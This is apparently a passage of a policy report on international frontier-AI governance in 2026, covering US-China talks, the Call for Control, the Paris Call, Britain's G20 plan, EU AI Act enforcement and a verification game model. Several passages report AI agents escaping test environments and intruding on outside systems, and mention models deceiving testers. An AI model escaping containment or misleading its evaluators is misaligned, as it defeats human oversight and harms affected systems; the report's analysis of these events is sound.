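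Keeping chips out of the talks has probably helped the talks survive, because neither side has to compromise on its main economic interest to discuss accidents. It also limits what they can achieve, since Beijing is unlikely to accept a limit on frontier development while Washington restricts the chips China needs to catch up. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September but wanted to keep those restrictions. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

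On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Beijing called the charge groundless. The dispute matters for the incident channel because an account of how an unreleased American model escaped its test environment could also help a competitor understand the model. Triolo told VOA that the channel would last only if it protected sensitive information.

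Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He argued that China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up, which makes any agreement on AI harder. The talks also depend on trade. Bessent and He handle both AI and trade, and the two countries' trade truce expires in January 2027. A new tariff war could easily interrupt the AI dialogue before the channel opens.

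### The unofficial dialogues

Experts from the two countries have kept talking during periods when officials were not. Brookings and Tsinghua University began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019 that includes retired officials. Since October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others have met in a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, these scientists proposed red lines for AI development. They said no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help anyone build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its designers or regulators about its ability to do these things. This list could serve as the incident channel's draft definition of an incident, so that crossing any line would require a call.

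Because unofficial participants commit nobody, they can explore such ideas, but their governments can also ignore them. On nuclear policy, for example, Asia Financial reported that formal talks stalled in 2024 while semi-official exchanges resumed, in which Chinese academics simply told the Americans that China's nuclear policy had not changed. The gap between official and unofficial talks seems smaller on AI. At a security conference in Beijing in September 2026, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, spoke of "a growing need" for cooperation, ABC News reported. Nine days later the presidents met in Washington and agreed to the dialogue.

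### Two countries deciding for the rest

Many governments object to leaving AI to the great powers. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan's foreign minister warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", Roytburg reported. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing would not restrict anyone's access to chips, but it would let the two governments decide which accidents matter. If they set the threshold at threats to their own national security, an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government website would probably fall below it. One government might also learn from the other about a danger to a third country and have no duty to warn that country.

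Defenders of direct talks argue that a wider agreement would mean little without the United States and China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, told the Associated Press that Trump and Xi did not need a formal agreement and only had to "create political space" by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. Other governments could then discuss those risks without seeming to take a side.

Nuclear diplomacy offers some support for each position. Within two months of agreeing on the hotline, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a partial nuclear test ban with Britain, and more than a hundred other countries later joined it. The two superpowers then led the drafting of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which also wrote into law the distinction between five nuclear powers and everyone else. States without nuclear weapons have complained about that distinction ever since.

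The reply is a good reason for Washington and Beijing to talk first, but a poor reason to keep the results to themselves. With little risk to their security, they could publish their definition of an incident and promise to warn any country affected by one. Other governments can't ask for either in these talks because they don't take part. Britain, which holds the G20 presidency in 2027, wants to use it to give those governments a larger part in writing the rules.

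## Middle powers and Britain's G20 plan

No middle power can order OpenAI or DeepSeek to delay a model, and none takes part in the talks between Washington and Beijing. Several nevertheless tried to lead on the risks of frontier AI in the autumn of 2026. Finland and Norway gathered support for an international institution, and France persuaded companies and governments to sign a joint text. Britain, which holds the G20 presidency in 2027, promised an agreement in that group of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union.

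### What states without leading AI companies can use

The number of countries backing a proposal matters most in the UN General Assembly, where members outvoted the United States on the scientific panel. Broad support makes a demand look legitimate, but it doesn't give inspectors access to laboratories.

Access to their markets gives middle powers more direct influence, since developers need foreign customers. Macron made this argument at the G7 in June, warning that fear of a shutdown would put buyers off American AI. A government could also refuse to buy models that outsiders have not tested. This threat is most credible from the EU or from many countries acting together. A small country that refuses a leading model mostly harms its own firms, and may lose a tool its banks need to defend against hackers.

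Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) advised Britain to build national strengths and alliances for leverage. But even expert testers need access to models, and two months later Anthropic launched a model that Britain's institute had not tested. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had to answer a question about it in Parliament.

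Neutrality helps a mediator, though it is a matter of degree. Norway and Finland belong to NATO, so Beijing will hardly see them as neutral, but neither has a frontier AI developer to protect.

Small states can also chair an existing body. Tanner and colleagues noted that ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A chair can put a subject on the agenda and circulate the first draft, but other governments have to agree to the text.

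Some researchers want middle powers to build their own frontier models together. The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) announced that two of the Forum's directors had signed a proposal for this by Yoshua Bengio and others. The proposal warned that countries without frontier models or the hardware to train them would have to choose between dependence and weakness. A shared model would take years and a lot of money, so in 2026 most governments relied on diplomacy.

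### The Call for Control

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, began phoning other leaders after staff at AI companies warned publicly about the speed of development. He argued that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). On 21 September, he and Finnish president Alexander Stubb launched a joint appeal as leaders gathered at the UN.

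The text, published in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), says AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. It makes three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
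3. UN member states should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The boldest part of the proposal is the new institution, which Støre compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the leaders asked governments only to "explore" the idea, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* noted that they had not specified the thresholds or created a compulsory testing regime. The text also calls for mandatory testing without saying which government should require it. Companies can promise to test their models, but only a government can make testing compulsory.

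Twenty-two leaders had signed by the launch on 21 September. They represented the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The list stayed open, so this count includes only signatures up to that date.

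Støre and Stubb won support from partners of both great powers for an institution with verification powers. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa had signed the agreement founding China's WAICO in July, while Australia, Singapore and the Emirates joined the American-led San Francisco Declaration in November. The promise not to widen the gap in access to AI's benefits probably helped. However, only five of the G20's 19 countries were on the list: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye.

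The United States, China, Britain, France and India were absent from the launch. The Call does not explain the American and Chinese absences, as Elbalad observed, and none of the five governments seems to have given a specific reason. Trump came closest the next day, when he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. China is unlikely to have objected to a role for the UN, which its ambassador praised that same week, but it would have found verification harder to accept.

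France may have preferred to lead its own initiative, since it was chairing the Security Council that month and its foreign minister wanted a global mechanism too. Britain also had a plan to announce, and may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington, as it perhaps did in Paris in 2025. India's absence is the most surprising, because its prime minister, Narendra Modi, had asked the G20 in November 2025 for a global compact on AI with human oversight, transparency and safety by design, according to The Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*.

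Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argued that the EU and the United States could already enforce European law and laws against hacking, and that the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end reckless behaviour. Treaties are slow, as he says, but laws against hacking usually require intent, which is hard to prove when an AI agent has escaped from a test. Most of the companies he wants to punish also answer mainly to an American government that has chosen a lighter approach. Governments can also enforce existing law while they negotiate a treaty.

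### The Paris Call, Canada and Singapore

On 9 November Macron chaired a meeting of about 50 people, some attending by video, that included leaders from eight countries, the US treasury secretary, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. It ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a set of commitments by governments and companies. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the call's contents.

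Developers promised to publish their models' known abilities, limits and risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and to build in ways to shut them down. The signatories will develop a common testing framework through the existing network of institutes and put non-sensitive results into a public repository in a standard format. Governments plan secure channels for whistleblowers. They also promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. This would especially help countries that use foreign models but have no authority over the developers.

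Only some of the participants signed the declaration. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten companies and six governments signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* also names Japan. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Burnham joined the discussion and offered the British institute's expertise, according to the government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), but BetaKit does not list Britain among the signatories.

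Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology specialist at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content but that it would never work without regulators to follow up. Several companies have not published the safety frameworks they promised in the Seoul commitments, which partly supports his view. But most have, so a voluntary promise can have some effect when it requires a company to publish something outsiders can look for. The public repository could work the same way.

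Canada signed both Calls. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, has discussed a "technology stability" board with other leaders, and its AI minister, Evan Solomon, hosted a meeting of like-minded ministers on 18 September. Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech* reported that Carney also urged the United States, China and France to cooperate with Canada on regulation, describing the four as the leading AI countries. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that when asked whether Canada was leading the international effort, Solomon pointed to planned domestic rules on chatbots and to $150 million for Bengio's work on safer AI.

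In October Canada and Britain renewed their partnership on AI security. They agreed to work on compatible standards, compare ways of testing models and consider exchanging staff, according to the government text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. They will also share sensitive findings through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. That gives officials a secure way to discuss a dangerous model but excludes most of the countries that signed the Call for Control.

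Singapore has mostly worked through experts. In April 2025 it hosted researchers from American and Chinese institutions, who agreed on a list of AI safety research priorities called the Singapore Consensus. Singapore and Rwanda had already written a guide to AI policy for small states. Such work avoids the hardest disputes, because scientists can agree on what to study without deciding who may inspect a company. The American chip rule of November also showed the limits of Singapore's good relations with both great powers.

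### Burnham's four guardrails

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 without much interest in AI. The journalist Rowland Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham and his team did not see it as a priority in itself. Burnham has since admitted that he needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico report.

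By September he was presenting Britain as a neutral broker. He told the UN General Assembly that he would put AI at the centre of the G20 presidency and seek agreement on a single set of global principles and standards. In the same speech he announced a partnership with the United States to defend critical infrastructure with AI, diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas* reported. The two announcements are in tension because Britain needs American trust to gain access to models and Chinese trust to broker an agreement, and steps that win one may lose the other.

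On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee what he wanted the "Manchester Compact" to contain. The Prime Minister's Office listed four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
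4. AI serves the public good, in science and medicine for example, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The requirements for openness and independent checks are the easiest to turn into rules. A law can set a deadline for reporting an incident or give a named body the right to examine a model. Britain has done neither for frontier models, which weakens its position when it asks other countries to do so. The guardrail on human control is harder to turn into a rule because researchers do not yet know how to guarantee that control, as the directors of Britain's institute had just warned Burnham. Governments could still agree that a developer must stop or slow down when it cannot show that a system is under control, but Burnham's list does not include that.

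The British institute is due to publish draft standards before the Miami summit in December 2026. These will probably show more about the plan than the guardrails do, because a standard has to specify what a developer measures and whom it tells.

| | Call for Control | Paris Call | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | Finland and Norway | France | Britain |
| Date | 21 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 | Proposed 30 November 2026, for agreement in November 2027 |
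| Support | 22 leaders at launch | Six governments and ten companies, by BetaKit's count | No signatories yet |
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluators | Common framework and public repository of results | Independent experts check how developers manage risks |
| Incidents | Governments share reports | Early warnings, including of loss of control | Developers report quickly |
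| New institution | UN members to explore one that enables verification | Signatories to study a cooperation mechanism | None announced |

The three plans overlap enough for governments to combine them. Britain and Norway have agreed to look for ways their initiatives could reinforce each other in international forums, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Elbalad reported that Carney welcomed Burnham's proposal the day after its announcement.

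The timetable is slow. G20 leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. If the British institute's estimate holds, the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete alone will double at least twice before then. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act, The Straits Times reported. But Politico expected him to avoid any major step in Miami, where he takes over the G20 presidency from Trump, and to begin private talks instead. The UN Dialogue in New York in May and the Geneva summit in June are useful deadlines between the Miami and Manchester meetings.

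### The precedent of 2009

According to Politico, Burnham hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, did after the 2008 financial crisis. Brown hosted the group's leaders in London on 2 April 2009, less than seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. They agreed on a package worth over $1 trillion for the International Monetary Fund, development banks and trade finance, and promised stricter oversight of hedge funds and credit-rating agencies.

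The leaders turned an existing group of regulators into the Financial Stability Board and brought in China, India, Brazil and other emerging economies. The board coordinates standards, and its members review one another's progress, but it cannot make law, so national regulators apply the results. Banking supervisors agreed on tougher capital requirements the following year, and governments then wrote them into their own rules. Carney chaired the board from 2011 to 2018, and his "technology stability" board seems to be named after it.

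Much of this would suit AI. Leaders could endorse a few goals, a permanent staff could work out the details, and each country could enforce them at home without accepting a global regulator. The G20 also includes nearly all the countries where companies build frontier models, including the United States and China.

But Brown had several advantages that Burnham lacks. By April 2009 the financial crisis had done its harm, and every G20 government was dealing with it. AI has caused alarming incidents, including the intrusions by escaped agents and a recent attack on Britain's work and pensions department, which Burnham said AI tools had enabled. None has hurt every G20 economy as the financial crisis did, and governments still disagree about how serious the danger is.

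The United States also wanted the London summit to succeed, and President Barack Obama helped settle a quarrel there between France and China over tax havens. In September 2026, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

Governments also had far more power over banks than they have over AI developers, which need neither a licence nor a rescue. Banks held licences, supervisors could already inspect their books, and many needed public money to survive. But one condition is better now, because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have asked governments for common standards, while most banks resisted stricter ones.

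Financial regulators could also build on international capital standards, which they had been negotiating since the 1980s. AI testing institutes began comparing their methods only in 2024, China is outside their network, and a model's ability to deceive its testers is much harder to measure than a bank's capital. Even the capital rules had a serious flaw before the crisis, because they let large banks use their own models to estimate some of their risks, and many banks badly underestimated them. Most AI companies similarly write their own safety frameworks and judge for themselves whether they have followed them.

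The G20's record on AI offers Burnham modest encouragement. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, examined 71 official documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that none described AI in terms of competition, a race or rivalry. He took this as evidence that the group can keep AI cooperation separate from other conflicts. The evidence is weak because governments were competing hard over AI for much of that time and the principles they adopted in 2019 were not binding. Still, Burnham can present a compact as a continuation of earlier G20 work.

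### American refusal and Chinese terms

The G20 normally works by consensus, so Washington could block the compact. The other members have a precedent for going ahead without Washington, since they adopted a declaration in Johannesburg in November 2025 despite a US boycott of the summit. But an AI agreement without the United States would leave out the government with authority over most frontier developers.

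The Trump administration might accept some of the content if Britain left enforcement to national governments, since American officials already test models at home and compare methods with foreign institutes. The administration objects mainly to an international authority, so Burnham could present the standards as shared methods that each government applies to its own companies.

That would make the third guardrail much weaker. To the US government, "independent experts" could mean American officials and contractors, while other countries would want to send their own experts or at least see the results. This is already a dispute, as the US government reportedly asked companies in 2026 to keep unreleased models from Britain's institute. If the compact left "independent" undefined, both governments could sign it without changing anything.

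China would bring the terms its ambassador had set out at the Security Council. Five G20 countries, including China, are founding members of WAICO, so Beijing would not be isolated in Manchester. It would probably ask for language against technology restrictions, which the United States would reject. Britain could leave chips out of the text, as Washington and Beijing have done in their own talks.

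Testing would be harder to agree on with Beijing, because a compact with independent checks would have to cover Chinese models before their release. Britain's closeness to Washington, including its signature on the San Francisco Declaration, will not help it make that request.

### A weak text with everyone or a stronger one with fewer

A senior figure familiar with the British discussions told Politico that the plan needed something like a "coalition of the willing", the term for the countries preparing security guarantees for Ukraine. Another thought the plan's success would be a huge victory for middle powers. Politico's comparison with the Ukraine coalition was less flattering, since that coalition has worked for almost two years on arrangements that do not yet exist.

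A G20 text that only repeated the four guardrails would add little to the Bletchley Declaration, even if every member signed it. It could be worthwhile if it also settled one practical matter, such as the definition of a serious incident, or created a small permanent staff. The Financial Stability Board shows that a body without legal powers can be useful when national regulators act on its work.

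A smaller group could promise more, but most of the likely members have few frontier developers to regulate, so their main tool would be their markets. They could agree to buy only models that had passed an independent test, or to require one before sale. If the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea did this together, American companies would have a strong commercial reason to comply. But Washington could respond with tariffs or restrict the members' access to American models, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. The rule would also do little about open-weight models, which people can download without buying anything.

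Britain does not have to choose between the two, because it could offer several texts, as it and South Korea did in Seoul. In Manchester, all G20 members could endorse the principles, while a smaller group could sign an annex on testing and purchasing that would also be open to companies and to countries outside the G20. Someone would need to keep asking what the signatories had done, or the annex could lapse, as the thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul did. South Korea is due to take over the G20 presidency in 2028, so part of that job would fall to a government that saw the earlier promise lapse.

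## Binding rules and why there is no global regime

No global treaty covers the dangers of frontier AI, and a text endorsed by every G20 member in Manchester would still not be law. The most demanding binding rules on frontier AI come from the EU, whose AI Act applies to any developer that offers its models in Europe. Governments have also negotiated a treaty on AI and human rights at the Council of Europe, but by late October 2026 only the EU had ratified it.

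### How the EU AI Act reaches foreign developers

The EU passed the AI Act in 2024. Under *Article 2*, the law applies to every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including companies "in a third country". General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks. The EU can therefore regulate OpenAI or Alibaba without US or Chinese approval, as long as the company offers its models in the EU.

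All these developers must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. The strictest duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". According to the law firm Steptoe's guide *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, the law presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold, which matters because an efficient developer could build a dangerous model with less computing.

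The EU AI Act's *Article 55* and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* set out what the developer of such a model must do:

1. Notify the Commission.
2. Evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking its safeguards.
3. Assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU.
4. Report serious incidents.
5. Protect the model and the computers it runs on against intruders.

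The Commission's list of risks includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Governments had named much the same dangers at Bletchley Park and in Seoul but did not require anyone to address them.

On 10 July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that shows companies how to comply. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the legal duties apply either way. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer is on the list. In *AI developers see EU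 code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) expected signatories to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

Mistral signed this code although it had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. Unlike the Seoul promise, the code is backed by a law that a regulator can fine Mistral for breaking.

### Fines and the first investigation

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until a year later. It can now impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can also demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order changes. Yicai reported that it can require a developer to withdraw a model from the market.

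The AI Office has few people for this work. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A panel of 60 independent experts supports it, and the Commission has opened a channel for whistleblowers (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*).

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered model security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training material.

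The harder case concerns the AI agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that the AI Office was looking into both companies. The office has asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' answers.

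The companies may argue that the Act does not cover models still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during tests, but would if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On that reading, the AI Office can act on an escape only after it has happened, which is a serious gap because companies use their strongest models internally for long periods before release.

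The AI Office also relies heavily on what developers tell it. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, noted that the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. Its signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

### What the EU postponed

The AI Act also regulates "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

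In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission proposed the Omnibus that November, arguing that companies could not comply before the technical standards were ready. The Trump administration was also attacking EU technology laws, threatening tariffs and accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code of practice.

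Late standards and pressure from European business probably contributed more to this delay than American pressure. The rules the US government had most reason to dislike, those on the most capable models, took effect on schedule, and the postponed rules also burden European banks, employers and manufacturers.

The larger test of American pressure will come when the Commission wants to fine an American AI company. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price", according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years.

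### Whether other states copy EU law

In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford describes two ways EU rules spread. Companies may follow them worldwide because one global product is cheaper than several, or foreign governments may write similar laws. Data protection is her strongest example. After the EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, Brazil and many other countries passed laws that resemble it.

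There is some evidence of the same pattern in AI. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes special duties on "high-impact" uses and on models trained with very large amounts of computing power. It also requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. Brazil's Senate passed a bill based on levels of risk in December 2024. The resemblance is partly superficial, though. South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

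Several countries have studied the categories in the EU's AI law, but few have adopted its penalties. Japan's 2025 AI law contains no penalties, Britain has no law on frontier models, and the Trump administration opposes the European approach. In 2023, before the EU had finished its own law, China required providers of public generative AI services to register and to control their output.

The effect through companies may be stronger. A developer trains a frontier model once, at great expense, so it has little reason to run separate safety tests or build separate security for Europe. But it can easily release the model in some places and not others. In 2024 Meta withheld its new models that handle both images and text from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. The EU's influence on such decisions depends on how much a company would lose by leaving its market.

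In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung expected EU rules to spread most readily through large American companies' high-risk systems. The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems, so the prediction remains largely untested. The EU also has little power over Chinese open-weight models, since fining the developer would not remove the copies already in use.

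### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has no capability thresholds and does not mention frontier AI.

In the text that the Council of Europe (2024) published, states take on the following duties, among others:

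- They must assess and reduce the risks of AI to human rights, and require testing before first use "where appropriate".
- They must give people whose rights AI has violated an effective remedy, including a way to complain.
- They must consider banning uses that are incompatible with human rights.
- They must have an independent body to oversee compliance, and report to the other member states within two years of joining.

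The duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, each state can either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". According to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, Norway will apply the principles to companies, the EU will rely on the AI Act, and Ukraine will take other measures.

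The convention's exemptions are broad. A state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, provided they respect international law, and national defence is excluded entirely. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights. The convention would therefore not cover an army's use of a frontier model or an ordinary training run at OpenAI. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expected the convention's treatment of private companies and national security to limit its effect. It also provides for no court or fines. States must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and they can leave on a few months' notice.

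By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The signatories included the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Israel, Switzerland and Ukraine. Only the EU had ratified it. The EU did so on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), after the European Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101 (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

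The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect more than three months after the fifth. The EU's ratification does not count toward those three because the EU is not a member state, so three of the four ratifications still needed must come from countries such as Norway or Ukraine. Even if all four arrived in December 2026, the treaty would not enter into force until 1 April 2027. China did not help negotiate the treaty and could join only after it enters into force, with the consent of every existing party.

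Governments gain a reputation for supporting the first binding AI treaty as soon as they sign, while most of its obligations wait for ratification. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls this "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). In the meantime, signatories must not defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification takes parliamentary time and may require new laws. Once in force, the treaty would also bring regular meetings where the other parties could interpret its vague terms, which some governments may not want.

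The EU could move first because it already had the AI Act. That fits an argument by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that states usually keep their treaties because many treaties demand little beyond what the members would have done anyway.

### Why hosting and binding pull apart

A summit host wants many signatures within a few days. Ministers can endorse a declaration without asking their parliaments, and the host can settle almost any objection by making the wording vaguer. Treaty negotiators, by contrast, need to know what each word requires, because a court or another government may hold their countries to it. They also have to agree on how to detect cheating, and each parliament can then delay or refuse ratification.

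Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) offers three measures for comparing such texts: how far a text obliges its parties, how precise it is, and how much power it gives an outside body to interpret and enforce it. A text can score high on one measure and low on the others.

| | Reach | Duties on frontier developers | Who checks | Consequence of a breach |
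|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi Declaration | 87 countries, the EU and IFAD | None | Nobody | None |
| WAICO agreement | 38 founding members | None published | No published inspection powers | None published |
| Council of Europe convention | 20 states and the EU signed; only the EU has ratified | Left largely to each state | National bodies, with reports to the other parties | Negotiation between states |
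| EU AI Act | 27 countries, plus foreign companies that sell there | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; removal from the market |

The EU has fewer members but can do more because it already has a legislature, courts and a shared market. No group that includes both the United States and China has anything comparable.

A treaty can be both broad and binding. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, began with 24 countries and the European Community, and every UN member eventually joined. It set precise limits on a few chemicals, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and later paid poorer countries to comply. Like those chemicals, frontier AI has few producers. But chemical companies could sell substitutes for the banned products, and no government saw aerosol propellants as a source of military advantage.

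### A two-state example of verification

A simple game shows why checking matters. Suppose two states must each decide whether to limit the development of dangerous AI or race ahead. The payoffs below are in arbitrary units, with state A's first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A and B both prefer mutual restraint, which is worth 3 to each, to a race, which is worth 2 to each. But if A expects B to restrain itself, A can get 4 by racing alone, and B reasons in the same way, so without a penalty both race.

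Now suppose they sign a treaty. If a state races secretly, the other detects it with probability p and imposes a penalty worth L. Racing alone then pays 4 − pL on average, while restraint pays 3. Restraint holds only if

3 ≥ 4 − pL, which means pL ≥ 1.

If the chance of detection is 0.25, the penalty L must be at least 4, enough to wipe out the cheater's whole payoff. The minimum falls to 2 if the chance is 0.5 and rises to 10 if it is 0.1, and governments might not believe anyone would impose a penalty that large. Better inspection therefore lets smaller, more credible penalties work.

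The penalty needed also depends just as much on the size of the temptation. If a secret lead in AI were worth 11 instead of 4, the penalty at a detection chance of 0.25 would have to be at least 32. A government that thinks AI will decide the balance of power for decades expects this kind of payoff. Trump's remark that "whoever wins SI wins" suggests he does too.

Fear of the technology has the opposite effect. Suppose a state believes that racing could cause a disaster that would leave it with nothing. If it puts the chance above one in four, the expected payoff of racing alone falls below 3, and the state prefers mutual restraint even with no penalty. Scientific evidence about loss of control could therefore partly substitute for inspectors, if both governments believed it.

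The model leaves out false alarms. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state with probability q, the condition becomes (p − q)L ≥ 1. With p at 0.25 and q at 0.05, the penalty has to rise from 4 to 5, and if inspectors were equally likely to accuse honest and cheating states, no penalty would work. This is a problem when an escaped AI agent can look like a deliberate attack.

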